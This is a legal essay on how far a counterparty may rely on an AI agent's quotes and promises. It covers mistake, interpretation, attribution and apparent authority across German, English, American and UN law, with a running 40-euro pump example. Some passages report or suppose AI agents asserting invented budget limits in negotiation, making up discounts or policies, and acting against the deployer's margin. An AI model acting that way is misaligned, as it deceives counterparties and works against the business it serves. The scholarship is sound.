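# What a reasonable counterparty may infer from an AI agent's statements and offers

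## The question and the law it starts from

Many businesses now use AI agents to deal with outsiders. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that sends messages or takes actions without a person approving each one. It might answer a customer's question, quote a price, or agree to a counteroffer. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares a plain language model to a copilot, which produces content on request, and an AI agent to an autopilot, which works toward a goal with little supervision. Calling software an agent does not make it one in law, where an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control.

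The deployer of an AI agent is the person or business that puts it to use. Whoever receives a message from the agent is the recipient, or the counterparty once the recipient and deployer are dealing with each other. Contract law mostly determines how far a recipient may rely on the message, though agency law and the law on false statements also apply. Most of the basic rules are older than computers, and courts developed them for people who joked, misspoke or left a zero off a number.

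Suppose a supplier of industrial pumps puts an AI agent in charge of sales enquiries. When a buyer writes in, the agent offers 100 pumps at 40 euros each instead of the usual 400, and the buyer accepts. A human at the supplier then looks at the order, which totals 4,000 euros for goods that normally sell for 40,000, and the supplier refuses to ship.

It is tempting to ask simply whether there is a deal. That lumps together four questions, which can have quite different answers:

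1. What did the message mean? A reply about 100 pumps at 40 euros could be a firm offer, a rough indication or an evident slip for 400.
2. Whose message was it? Nobody at the supplier wrote it or saw it before it went out, so something has to connect it to the supplier. Lawyers call that step attribution.
3. What did the buyer know, and what should the buyer have known? A wholesaler who has bought the same pump for years is in a different position from someone pricing pumps for the first time.
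4. What follows? A court might hold the supplier to the price, find that no contract ever came about, let the supplier cancel, or award one side money.

A buyer can win on one of these and still lose the case. Even if the words clearly meant 40 euros and came from the supplier, the buyer may get nothing if they admit they knew the figure was wrong.

### Offers, facts and mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) takes its definition of an offer from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. An offer is a "manifestation of willingness to enter into a bargain" that justifies the recipient in thinking that agreeing to it will conclude the bargain. An acceptance is that agreement, given in the way the offer invites or requires. Under the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), an offer binds the person who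 makes it even before anyone accepts, unless that person has excluded this effect.

An invitation to make offers opens the bargaining, but the recipient cannot form a contract by accepting it. A catalogue is the usual example. If the pump agent had written that prices start at around 40 euros depending on the model, the buyer's order would be the offer, and the supplier could turn it down.

A statement of fact, by contrast, describes how things are, for example that the pumps are in stock, that they tolerate salt water, or that the supplier's policy allows returns for 60 days. It need not promise anything, but if it is false it can still create liability on other grounds. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports on the position of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce takes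 the view that liability for negligent misstatement, deceit or defamation may arise where a person or company has adopted, authorised or held out what the AI produced.

Contract law generally sorts messages into these categories by an objective standard: a message means what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would take it to mean, whatever its author privately intended. Justice Blackburn gave the classic statement in Smith v Hughes, an English case of 1871 about a buyer who thought he was getting old oats and got new ones. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance* quotes his statement that a man who behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he was agreeing is bound as if he had meant to agree. *The Objective Theory of Contract* (1974) contrasts this standard with a rival version in which the reasonable person is an eavesdropper.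 The two versions often give the same result, but they can differ when someone has made a mistake, because the eavesdropper may not know what the recipient knows.

A unilateral mistake is a mistake that only one party to the contract makes. (A supplier who meant to charge 40 euros and regretted it the next day has made a bad bargain, which is something else.) Legal systems disagree about what such a mistake does:

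- In English law it typically leaves the contract standing unless the other party knew of it, according to Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*.
- In the United States the first Restatement virtually ruled out undoing a contract for one party's mistake, and *Unilateral Mistake* finds the second significantly different.
- German law lets a person who never meant to make a declaration with that content cancel it, at a price.

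A buyer has actual knowledge of the mistake if they realised that 40 was wrong. The law also ascribes knowledge of the mistake to a buyer if a reasonable person in the same position would have realised it. This is called constructive knowledge, and a buyer can have it while sincerely believing in the bargain.

### Why the law protects reliance, and when it stops

In the best-known American illustration, Zehmer signed a paper selling a farm to Lucy and later insisted that it was a joke. The Virginia court enforced the sale in 1954 because Zehmer's words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious agreement. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) treats judging agreement by words and conduct as a practical necessity, since nobody can inspect another person's intentions, and so people can only plan around what others visibly say and do.

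Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, reads the objective standard more modestly, as a rule of evidence. On this view, courts care what the parties really agreed, but they disregard Zehmer's later story because a man who wants his farm back has a strong motive to invent one. Hoffman largely accepts this reading in *Agentic...Zombies?*, a 2026 commentary on Toomey's article, and adds that if "my agent did it, not me" worked as a defence, deployers would use AI agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents write.

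Philosophers have looked for a moral basis for contract law, but the pump case is awkward for their theories. Charles Fried held that contract law enforces promises because people ought to keep them, whether or not anyone has relied on them. T. M. Scanlon based the duty to keep a promise on the assurance it gives and the harm that follows when that assurance fails. But Scanlon's principle of fidelity applies to someone who voluntarily and intentionally leads another to expect something, and the supplier never intended anyone to expect pumps at 40 euros. Scanlon also defends a broader duty to take care in leading others to form expectations, which fits the case better. Under that duty, the complaint against the supplier is carelessness, and it is less obvious that a careless supplier should have to pay the full value of the bargain.

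This makes a large difference to the damages. Expectation damages, the standard remedy for breach, put the buyer in the position they would have been in had the seller performed. If the pumps really are worth 400 euros each and the buyer has not yet paid, that is 36,000 euros. Reliance damages return the buyer to their position before the deal, which might mean 600 euros for a lorry booked to collect the pumps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lon Fuller and William Perdue with observing in 1936 that the two measures can converge where there are plenty of sellers, since a buyer who takes one offer gives up another just as good. Here the measures are far apart because no one else was selling at 40 euros, so the buyer gave up nothing comparable.

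Germany's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* addresses this gap by requiring a person who cancels for mistake to compensate the other side for the harm it suffered by trusting the declaration, up to the value of the deal to that side. If a court treated the 40-euro quote as such a mistake, the supplier could cancel the sale but would have to pay for the lorry. It would not have to pay for the lorry if the buyer knew of the mistake or negligently missed it.

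Most of the reasons for protecting reliance explain that last condition, which has counterparts elsewhere. A buyer who knows that the price is wrong has not been misled by it. An objective standard also has no problem of proof to solve once it is clear that both sides knew 40 was not the intended price. Hoffman notes that even Lucy had to believe in the sale, because the test in that case asks both what a reasonable person would have understood and whether the person suing shared that understanding. The German code treats secret reservations similarly. A declaration is not void because the speaker privately does not mean it, unless the recipient knows of the reservation.

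Constructive knowledge needs a further argument, because a buyer who honestly missed the mistake did rely on the price. One argument is that the objective standard already contains the limit. *Great Debates in Contract Law* follows Mindy Chen-Wishart here: a reasonable observer sometimes ought to realise that people do not mean what they appear to say, and the apparent meaning is then not the objective one. Another argument rests on fault. Cohen (2026), in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, connects versions of the objective theory to the fault of a party who did not read the other side's document, or never learned what is normal. The buyer could have asked "is 40 euros right?" in one line of text, but it is much harder to say whether this buyer had to ask, since sellers do clear old stock at absurdly low prices.

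### What changes when an AI agent writes the message

A printed price list can be wrong only about prices, but an AI agent can also be wrong about delivery dates, warranties and import duties, and its prose is equally polished whether or not the deployer gave it any information on the subject. Gervais and Nay point out that natural language triggers the habits people use to read one another's intentions. Those habits work fairly well with human sales representatives, because someone who can talk fluently about a pump's seals for ten minutes probably also knows its price. Fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge when the speaker is an AI agent.

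An AI agent can state an invented figure as confidently as a correct one, whereas a person who is unsure of a price will often hedge or check. *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026), on AI in contract drafting and negotiation, lists unpredictable behaviour and "hallucinations", the usual name for such inaccurate output, among the technology's accuracy problems.

Some of the invention looks strategic. Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence a hundred times. One was instructed to keep costs down and obtain the source code, the other to maximise revenue and protect intellectual property. Neither received a template or a playbook. Every session ended in agreement, but the agents asserted budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. The result calls for some caution because Gervais and Nay describe the tactics as consistent without giving a frequency, and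 because an AI coding tool designed and ran most of the experiment. Human negotiators also bluff about budgets, but they usually have a real budget in mind, whereas these agents had no actual budget.

In the guide published with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, calls a system deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. The output of a non-deterministic system falls within a range of probabilities and may be impossible to predict in a particular case. If the pump agent is non-deterministic, it might answer the same enquiry with a price of 400 euros on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, and the supplier may be unable to reproduce the mistake afterwards.

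The most important difference is that people chose the terms older machines offered, directly or through a rule, whereas no one chooses the terms an AI agent settles. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a spectrum that begins with the parking machine, which communicates terms a person fixed in advance. An airline's pricing algorithm is further along, because no one at the airline may know today's fare, but the airline programmed the rule that produces it. The AI agent is at the far end. A commentary from the University of Ottawa expresses doubt that the people behind such systems are offerors in any known sense, since they have "no clue if or when the system will make an offer" and no idea what its terms will be.

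Questioning an AI agent afterwards does not establish why it agreed to a price. Hoffman observes in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that the agent composes a new explanation each time it is asked, rather than recalling anything, so its answers may differ. UNCITRAL's drafters kept the words "autonomous" and "decision" out of key provisions to avoid suggesting that software has a will of its own.

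Toomey imagines two language models, with no human purpose behind either, exchanging an offer of a thousand widgets and an enthusiastic yes. The exchange would look like a contract to a bystander, but Toomey thinks enforcing it would be absurd, because it is not clear that the words mean anything and no reason for enforcing contracts applies. If clouds happened to spell out a sentence, no one would have said it. Hoffman replies that disputes will rarely look like that, since a supplier will have deployed the agent and a buyer may have spent money relying on its message. This seems right about the pumps, where people on both sides have something to lose, but it leaves open what the supplier should owe when no person chose the price.

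English guidance on AI contract formation is limited. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement covers liability for AI harms but leaves out contract formation, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes. The statement is built around features of AI that Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* lists as unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and the user's limited control. Zhai's *Autonomous systems* (2026) argues that ordinary contract law is flexible enough to deal with unexpected output without a special regime.

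An AI agent's message can also be wrong for different reasons. A malfunction is wrong output caused by the system failing to do what it was set to do. For example, the pump agent malfunctions if the supplier set it to quote the list price and it drops a zero.

An AI agent is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its deployer wants. The pump agent is misaligned if it tries to close orders at the expense of the supplier's margin, and its messages may look normal while it does so.

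Kolt treats misalignment as a version of an old problem in economics, which is how to get people to serve your interests when you delegate a task to them and cannot see everything they do. A sales representative on commission, for example, may discount too freely. Either fault could have produced the 40-euro quote, and the buyer would have read the same words. If a misaligned agent had cut the price to 380 euros instead, it would have looked like an ordinary discount.

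## How a statement is read from the recipient's side

Legal systems that share the objective standard still differ over who the reasonable reader is and how much that reader knows. These differences rarely matter for a routine order, but they do when the sender meant something other than what the words convey and the recipient had some suspicion of this.

### Four versions of the objective standard

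German law derives the standard from sections 133 and 157 of its Civil Code. Section 133 requires a court to look for the speaker's real intention rather than cling to the literal sense of the words. Section 157, in the translation in LawEuro's *Title 3. Contract*, requires courts to interpret contracts "as required by good faith, taking customary practice into consideration". Richter's lecture slides, *Grundlehren des Bürgerlichen Rechts* (2026), combine the two into a two-step test. If the recipient recognised what the speaker really meant, that meaning prevails. If not, the court adopts the objective recipient's viewpoint (*objektiver Empfängerhorizont*), which is how a reasonable person in the recipient's position had to understand the statement. Only the real intention counts for a will, because a will has no recipient to protect.

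The first step applies even when the words are plainly wrong. In a 1920 German case, both parties to a sale used the Norwegian word *haakjöringsköd* for whalemeat, although it means shark meat. The contract was for whalemeat. Canaris and Grigoleit (2004), in *Interpretation of Contracts*, point out that neither side had relied on the dictionary meaning. They also consider a buyer who would prefer shark meat, which is worth more, and who knows that the seller is using the wrong word. The seller still owes whalemeat, and a buyer who does not want that deal should point out the mistake.

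A few scholars object that someone who later looks the word up might start making plans based on its ordinary meaning. In *Die Auslegung von empfangsbedürftigen Willenserklärungen bei Nutzung von Empfangsvorrichtungen*, an article on messages that arrive through letterboxes and messengers, Heil (2026) replies that a person who discovers such a mismatch should ask.

The second step also reads the statement from this particular recipient's position, not that of an average passer-by. That position includes the surrounding circumstances, the recipient's line of trade, what the recipient knew and the history between the parties. In one of Heil's examples, a landlord lets two plots, numbered 324/21 and 652/21, to the same tenant. The two men have mixed up the numbers in all their dealings. The tenant has recently noticed this and kept quiet. A letter then arrives ending the lease of 324/21. A stranger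 would read the letter literally, but the tenant has to read it as notice for 652/21, even if he does not think of the mix-up as he reads.

Article 8 of the United Nations sales convention (CISG), which governs many cross-border sales between businesses, has a similar structure. Under the text in CISG-online's *Art. 8 CISG*, a statement has the meaning the speaker intended if the other party "knew or could not have been unaware what that intent was". Otherwise it means what a reasonable person "of the same kind as the other party" would have understood in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the negotiations, the parties' established practices, trade usages and what the parties did afterwards.

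The phrase "could not have been unaware" requires more than ordinary carelessness, according to the CISG Advisory Council's *Mistake, fraud, misrepresentation and initial impossibility in CISG contracts* (2023), an opinion by a group of sales-law scholars. The opinion applies the phrase to people who deliberately ignore the obvious or recklessly fail to make the enquiries an honest person would make, and says it may also cover someone who innocently misses something very obvious. Fogt, writing on the convention's knowledge tests, lists the phrase as disputed. A careless recipient can still lose under the second rule, because a court compares them with a reasonable person who would have paid attention.

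American law sets a lower bar. Section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, "Whose Meaning Prevails", which appears in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, also starts with any meaning the parties shared. If they attached different meanings, the first party's meaning prevails when the second knew or had reason to know of it and the first was not equally aware of the second's. If neither party had that advantage, neither meaning prevails and there may be no contract.

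English courts give the least weight to shared intention. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that private understandings do not count when a court decides whether a contract exists, according to Building Law Monthly's *The Ingredients of a Binding Contract*. A written contract can even have a meaning that neither party intended. 33 Bedford Row's *Rectification (Collatory Case)* describes rectification, a court's power to correct the document, as the "safety-valve" for such cases.

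Suppose two companies agree on a price of 10,000 Canadian dollars but sign a document that states the price in US dollars. A German court would read the document as meaning Canadian dollars. An English court would have to correct the document, and the Advisory Council notes that the court may refuse if the claimant has waited so long that correction would be unfair to the other side. Canaris and Grigoleit would treat the document only as a presumption, which either party could rebut by proving what both had intended.

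Estates Gazette's *Contracts* explains that English courts also exclude the negotiations from the background they use to interpret a contract. Article 8 expressly includes them. This difference could matter with an AI agent, because a buyer may exchange thirty messages with it before signing a one-page order. The recipient must also have believed in the apparent deal, as in Lucy's case, because *Smith v Hughes* protects only someone who contracts "upon that belief".

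### The passenger called "not yet known"

In September 2009 a man booked two return flights from Dresden to Larnaca, Cyprus, on an airline's website. He did not yet know who would come with him, so in both name fields for the second passenger he typed "noch unbekannt", German for "not yet known". The form carried a notice that names could not be changed after booking and had to match the passenger's identity document. The airline's system sent a confirmation the same day, made out in part to "Mr. Noch unbekannt", and debited 365.42 euros for both seats.

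When the man telephoned with a name, the airline treated his request as a name change and refused it. He could have cancelled and booked again for his companion but chose not to. He flew alone, then sued for the second fare and for the compensation that EU law grants to passengers who are denied boarding.

Two courts in Dresden dismissed the man's claim. The second reasoned that the airline could only understand an entry in a name field as a name. On this view, he had bought a seat for a passenger called Noch unbekannt, and the airline could keep the money.

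In *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012, case X ZR 37/12), Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, held that the person or company using a computer system makes and receives declarations, not the system itself. The meaning of a message therefore depends on how a human addressee may understand it in good faith and in the light of custom, not on how the system will probably interpret and process it. The court considered this the only approach compatible with sections 133 and 157 of the German Civil Code.

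The airline had not installed a check on the name fields because of the cost, so its software accepted any string of letters as a name. If the way the software processed an entry had determined its meaning, the man's request would have become a booking for a person who does not exist. Anyone at the airline who read the entry would have seen that he wanted to name his companion later, and the court held that the airline had to understand it that way.

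This reading settled what the man's own message meant, but the airline also had to have agreed. The two messages appeared to match, because the confirmation repeated his words. The court also accepted that an automatic message can conclude a contract if it does more than acknowledge receipt and announces that the company will carry out the order without reservation.

The notice counted against the man because it expressly ruled out naming the passenger later, which made it clear that the passenger's identity was essential to the airline. A reasonable customer who then received a confirmation for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" had no reason to see it as more than the booking system's automatic reaction. He could not infer that the airline had decided to grant him a right it had just ruled out, and which he had requested by using the form for something it was not designed to do. The debit did not show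 consent either.

The parties had therefore never agreed on who the second passenger was, so they had no contract for that seat. The airline had no legal ground for keeping 182.71 euros, half the total, and had to return it under the law of unjust enrichment. It had not shown any costs or lost booking to set against the refund. The man's claim for compensation failed because it required a confirmed booking, and he had to pay seven-tenths of the legal costs.

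Some commentators take the judgment to mean that a business evidently refuses any entry its form does not provide for. Menke rejects this reading in the 2026 doctoral thesis *Auslegung von Willenserklärungen und Verträgen im automatisierten Geschäftsverkehr*, arguing that the court understood the odd entry and that the contract failed only because the airline had not accepted that entry. Menke's reading seems better, and it means that whether a contract is formed depends mainly on the message the machine sends back.

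### If an AI agent had answered

Suppose the airline uses an AI agent instead of a form. The man writes that he needs two seats but does not know who will take the second. The agent replies that this is no problem, that it has booked both seats, and that he can supply the name up to 48 hours before departure.

The 2012 judgment does not decide this case, but the same test now mostly favours the traveller. The original confirmation repeated his words with no sign that the airline had considered them. The new reply identifies his request, grants it and adds a deadline he never mentioned, so a human reader would take it as an answer. It also states that the booking has gone through, which comes close to the unreserved promise to perform that the court looked for in an automatic acceptance. Fluent prose adds little on its own, so if the agent had only thanked him warmly for booking a seat for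 Mr. Noch unbekannt, he would be no better off than in 2009.

The notice could still cause the traveller trouble if the airline continues to display it, because it appears to conflict with the airline's chat reply. He can argue that there is no conflict, because supplying a name for the first time is not obviously a name *change*. He can also argue that a direct answer to his question is better evidence of what the airline will do for him than a general warning. Both arguments weaken as the warning becomes more explicit. If the website stated that customers must name every passenger when they book, and that chat replies cannot alter this rule, a reasonable traveller would at least have to ask whether the website or the chat reply was right.

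Because the recipient's knowledge counts, the airline might owe the seat to one customer but not to another who received the same reply. A travel agent who books with the airline every week, and knows that it always refuses such requests, could not reasonably rely on the reply. A customer who had coaxed it out of the airline's AI agent after several refusals would also struggle to rely on it. Canaris and Grigoleit explain that a self-centred reading can look reasonable from one party's perspective and still fail the requirement of good faith.

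The reply would be harder to judge if it were vaguer, for example if the agent wrote that names can "usually" follow later. On a widely held German view, a court should resolve such doubts against the business using the automated system, by analogy with the rule on unclear standard terms. Penné (2024), in *Die analoge Anwendung von § 305c Abs. 2 BGB auf die Auslegung*, questions the analogy because the drafters of the Civil Code deliberately left out a general rule of this kind. Menke rejects it too. Without the analogy, a court might well conclude that the parties had not agreed about the second passenger, and the traveller would again get a refund but no seat.

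If the clear version of the reply creates a contract, the traveller can demand the seat itself, unless the airline can cancel the contract for mistake. The missing booking would also no longer defeat a claim for compensation.

### Messages that no human reads

The court imagined a human addressee, but the booking system had confirmed the flights automatically. Companies usually deploy AI agents so that nobody has to read each message.

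A simpler version of this problem arises in German law when a letter goes unopened. A declaration takes effect once it has reached the recipient's sphere of control and the recipient would normally take notice of it. A letter can therefore end a lease even if the tenant never opens it, but then there is no reader whose actual understanding could determine what the letter means.

Heil proposes reading an unopened letter from a *hypothetical* recipient's viewpoint, as this recipient would have had to understand it on reading it at the normal time. German courts read certain acceptances that do not have to reach anyone as an uninvolved outsider would. Heil argues that a letter in a letterbox is different because it has a recipient, who has not looked. The rules on receipt put the risk of not looking on that person, and they should not change what the letter means. In the example of the two plots,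 the unopened letter still ends the lease of 652/21, because the tenant knew about the muddle.

Heil's proposal works quite well for an AI agent that receives messages, although Heil does not discuss AI. Suppose a buyer has for years ordered a particular model of pump by writing "the small ones". The supplier then hands its inbox to an AI agent that has no access to old orders, and the agent picks another model for the next order. On Heil's approach, that order still means the usual model, because the supplier would have understood it that way.

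Part of this argument does not carry over to AI agents. Heil observes that the hypothetical reading of a letter usually anticipates a real one, so a tenant who opens it a day late can rely on what he finds. A human may never read an AI agent's inbox, in which case there is no normal time of reading and no obvious person to imagine as the reader. It still seems fair for the supplier to bear the risk, since it chose to leave its messages unread. But a court would need to choose the imagined reader, because a sales clerk and an engineer might understand the same order differently. The most natural candidate is the employee who would have handled the order if the supplier had not automated the job.

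Heil also distinguishes a letterbox from a human messenger. Suppose the landlord gives his notice orally to the tenant's wife, who knows that he always swaps the numbers and realises at once which plot he means, but then forgets to tell her husband. Heil thinks her understanding should count because she would have passed on a corrected message, whereas a letterbox cannot understand its contents.

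An AI agent is hard to place here. It may work out from the context that a buyer who typed "P-40" wants the P-400, and enter the right model in the order system, much as the wife would have corrected the plot number. Whether it understands anything is debatable, but a court might not have to decide that. Heil's test for the messenger is whether the message, if passed on now, would reach the recipient in the sense the sender intended, and the agent's records could show what it would have passed on. (Whether a company *knows* of a mistake that its software could have detected is a separate problem, which came up in the Singapore case of Quoine v B2C2.)

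When both sides use software, their messages may consist of codes that no person would read unaided. Menke treats the technical protocols as part of commercial custom, so a court can translate the code into plain text and interpret the result as usual. An unexpected entry in an existing field of a web form, such as "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known"), can therefore still have a meaning. Data in a field the form never contained does not count as received unless the system processes it.

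Some scholars would read a message to a machine as the sender expected the machine to interpret it. Menke objects that this contradicts the basic method, which looks for the sender's declared intention and limits only how much effort the recipient must make to discover it. Menke thinks businesses would still have defences against customers who exploit blind spots in their software. If a customer slips a new term into an acceptance, German law treats the acceptance as a new offer. The software's routine reply to that offer may not amount to consent, just as the airline's confirmation did not. A customer who deliberately deceives the business also risks losing the contract.

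### Whether it matters that software wrote the message

A traveller who knows that an AI agent is answering has reason to trust the answer less, but its meaning is usually the same. A promise that he can name his companion later describes the same arrangement whether it comes from a clerk or from software. If he has heard that AI agents sometimes invent policies, he has learned that the promise may be unauthorised or wrong, but not what the airline meant instead.

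For sales of goods, Article 8 of the sales convention lets the speaker's intent prevail over the apparent meaning only if the recipient knew, or could not have been unaware, what that intent was. The buyer who wanted shark meat knew exactly what the seller meant, but a recipient who is only suspicious of software in general has no other meaning to put in place of the apparent one.

Automation affects meaning when it shows that the words don't express a decision on the point. If a clerk had typed a confirmation for "Mr. Noch unbekannt", the man could have argued that the clerk had noticed his condition and accepted it. But the system copied whatever customers entered, so the same words were no evidence of what the airline wanted.

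Menke distinguishes two kinds of intention. A business that automates its dealings has no specific intention about each message, but it does have a general intention to do business through the system, and that suffices for a valid declaration. The general intention therefore suffices in the new version of the case, even though no employee considered the traveller's request. If a specific intention were required, an AI agent could conclude a contract only if a person approved the terms, which would defeat the purpose of deploying one. The recipient need not investigate whether a particular message stays within the general intention.

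According to Menke, a recipient who can tell that a message is automated should take this into account only where the ordinary principles of interpretation require it, particularly where the message itself reveals a different intention. If the pump agent quotes "the list price of 400 euros less 10 per cent, which is 40 euros", the buyer can see that the supplier meant 360. If it writes only "40 euros", the buyer cannot see the calculation, so the supplier cannot use it to reinterpret the figure, although such a low price may still alert the buyer to a mistake.

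Custom could change this, because both section 157 and Article 8 take account of trade usage. If businesses in some trade came to treat an AI agent's quotes as provisional until an order confirmation arrived, a quote in that trade would be only an invitation to make an offer. A deployer can get the same effect sooner with a visible notice at the top of the chat, as long as the agent does not then tell the buyer that the deal is done.

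## Whose statement it is, and how much authority it carries

Even if a court reads the pump agent's message as a firm offer at 40 euros, it may still have to decide whether the offer was the supplier's, since nobody at the supplier chose that figure. Lawyers usually approach this question, called attribution, by comparing the software to a tool, a messenger who may garble the message, or an employee with authority to make deals. The choice of comparison affects what the buyer may infer about the supplier's consent and who pays when the software goes beyond its instructions.

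### Tools, messengers and employees

If the AI agent is a tool, its output is the supplier's own act, just as a letter is the act of the person who typed it. The buyer may infer that the supplier chose to do business through this software and to be bound by its output, even if nobody approved this particular price. The supplier bears the loss when the output exceeds the supplier's instructions, unless it can rely on the rules on mistake. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the same principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the output.

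The messenger comparison assumes that the supplier settled on a message and the software garbled it on the way. Courts often dealt with such errors in telegrams. In Ayer v Western Union, decided in Maine in 1887, a timber dealer offered 800,000 laths (thin strips of wood) at "two ten net cash", meaning $2.10 per thousand. The telegraph company dropped the word "ten", and the buyer accepted at $2.00. The court held the dealer to the lower price. It reasoned that a person who chooses to send an offer by telegraph should bear the telegraph's errors, since the recipient has no say in that choice. The dealer recovered the difference, about $80, from the telegraph company.

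English judges, by contrast, decided in 1870 that a telegraph clerk has authority to transmit only what the sender wrote, so a garbled版 message does not bind the sender. German law treats the garbling like the sender's own mistake, so the sender may cancel the contract but owes reliance damages.

All three answers depend on comparing the message that arrived with an original. When the pump agent copies 400 from the price list and drops a zero, the price list can serve as the original. But if a buyer complains about slow delivery and the agent makes up a 10 per cent discount to placate them, there is no original, because the supplier never wrote anything about a discount. The buyer of the laths could infer that a person had decided on a price and that the telegram probably stated it, but a buyer dealing with an AI agent often can't infer this.

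An employee, unlike a messenger, has some room to decide. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer science and law both recognise that instructions to an agent leave things out, a problem called under-specification. Agency law deals with the gaps through two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority is the agent's power to bind the principal when others reasonably believe, because of the principal's own conduct, that the agent is authorised.

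If a supplier puts someone behind a sales desk, a buyer may infer that the supplier consents to ordinary sales on ordinary terms. The supplier must then honour a 10 per cent discount even if it had privately forbidden discounts, though it can take the matter up with the employee afterwards. If the employee exceeds even this apparent authority, the supplier owes nothing, but the buyer can usually sue the employee for claiming authority he lacked.

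When an AI agent makes the statement, there is no employee for the supplier or the buyer to pursue. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems cannot give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility because they lack legal personality. A buyer whose claim against the supplier fails may also have difficulty suing the company that built the model. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the remaining gaps in liability particularly concern model developers.

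A business can build limits into the systems around its AI agent, whereas a manager can only instruct and supervise a sales representative. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering, particularly the division of work between a client program and a server, addresses several concerns of agency law, arguably more strongly than the discipline the law applies to human agents. For example, the supplier could set its order system to reject any pump price below 300 euros, whatever the agent has written to the buyer. This supports putting the loss on the deployer if the test is who was in the best position to prevent the harm, which the law firm FKKS asks in its blog post *Agentic AI Part II*. FKKS regards the American answer as unsettled.

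### What the statutes settle

Article 7 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in 2024 for states to enact, treats an automated system as a tool. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, for instance by accepting the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. A court may not refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected.

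The supplier therefore cannot escape the 40-euro quote by showing that the figure was a complete surprise or that nobody there knew about the individual operations behind it. Surprise may still help the supplier under other rules, such as those on mistake or the Model Law's optional Article 8 on unexpected actions.

It can be less obvious who "uses" a system. Suppose the supplier rents its AI agent from a software company, which runs it on its own servers. UNCITRAL's guide looks for the person with the strongest link to the action. It lists several factors that may matter:

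- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade custom and the parties' earlier dealings

Most of these point to the supplier. The supplier may have a claim against the software company for providing a bad product, but the buyer need not wait for the outcome of that separate dispute.

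Attribution in this sense only connects the output to a person instead of the machine. It doesn't establish that the message came from the supplier's system, so a fraudster who imitates the supplier's chat window raises a separate problem of authentication. It also doesn't change agency law. If a broker uses an AI agent to sell the supplier's pumps, Article 7 may attribute the quote to the broker, but whether the broker could bind the supplier depends on ordinary agency law.

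American law reached a similar position much earlier. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". It also covers contracts between an electronic agent and a person. According to Hoffman, 49 states have adopted the section, and its official comment explains that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine".

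The drafters treated an "electronic agent", despite its name, as a tool of the person who uses it. They assumed that the software would work within its preset programming. But they also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that could act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Hoffman reads section 14 as legally attributing whatever the agent did to the deployer. The wording is a little more modest, providing that a contract *may* be formed through an agent's actions. It defeats the objection that no human reviewed the deal, but a court still has to decide whether the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance, and whether the buyer knew that something was wrong.

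### Apparent authority without an agent

Deborah DeMott was the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law. In a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, she argues that AI agents are not agents in law but that apparent authority can still protect the people who deal with them. Mik (2026) sets out her argument in a mostly admiring review, *A Warning on Agentic AI*.

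Software cannot consent to act for a principal or owe a principal loyalty, and DeMott calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". But apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see what passed between principal and agent, and a buyer dealing with an AI agent has the same difficulty. The buyer cannot look up the agent's instructions or tell whether it is working properly. DeMott thinks the doctrine could supply "anchor points for liability" where someone holds out a "non-person tool" in dealings with others. A supplier could not then defend itself by saying it never told its software to offer discounts.

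DeMott does not want to apply all of agency law to AI agents, partly because a principal is ordinarily treated as knowing whatever its agent knows, which could be a great deal with an AI agent.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the same idea to customer-service chatbots. Its argument about incentives is close to Hoffman's: if a business could disown its chatbot's promises, it would save money by replacing staff with a poor system, and customers would pay for the errors.

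Mik has two objections to applying apparent authority to software. First, if the software is a tool, its user is responsible anyway, so the doctrine may be redundant. Second, the doctrine depends on what the recipient believes about an agent's authority, so the recipient must perceive two entities. Mik doubts that a customer dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website would see the bot as separate from Amazon. (In the Canadian case Moffatt v Air Canada, the tribunal likewise treated a chatbot as part of the airline's website.) The doctrine would be even harder to apply where the software works invisibly or where two AI agents deal with each other.

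Mik seems right about the shopping website. But some AI agents have a name, call the company "they" and offer to check with the sales team, and a recipient may well see such an agent as a representative with limited authority. A personal assistant that writes "I'm contacting you on behalf of Ms Weber" practically says that it and Ms Weber are separate parties.

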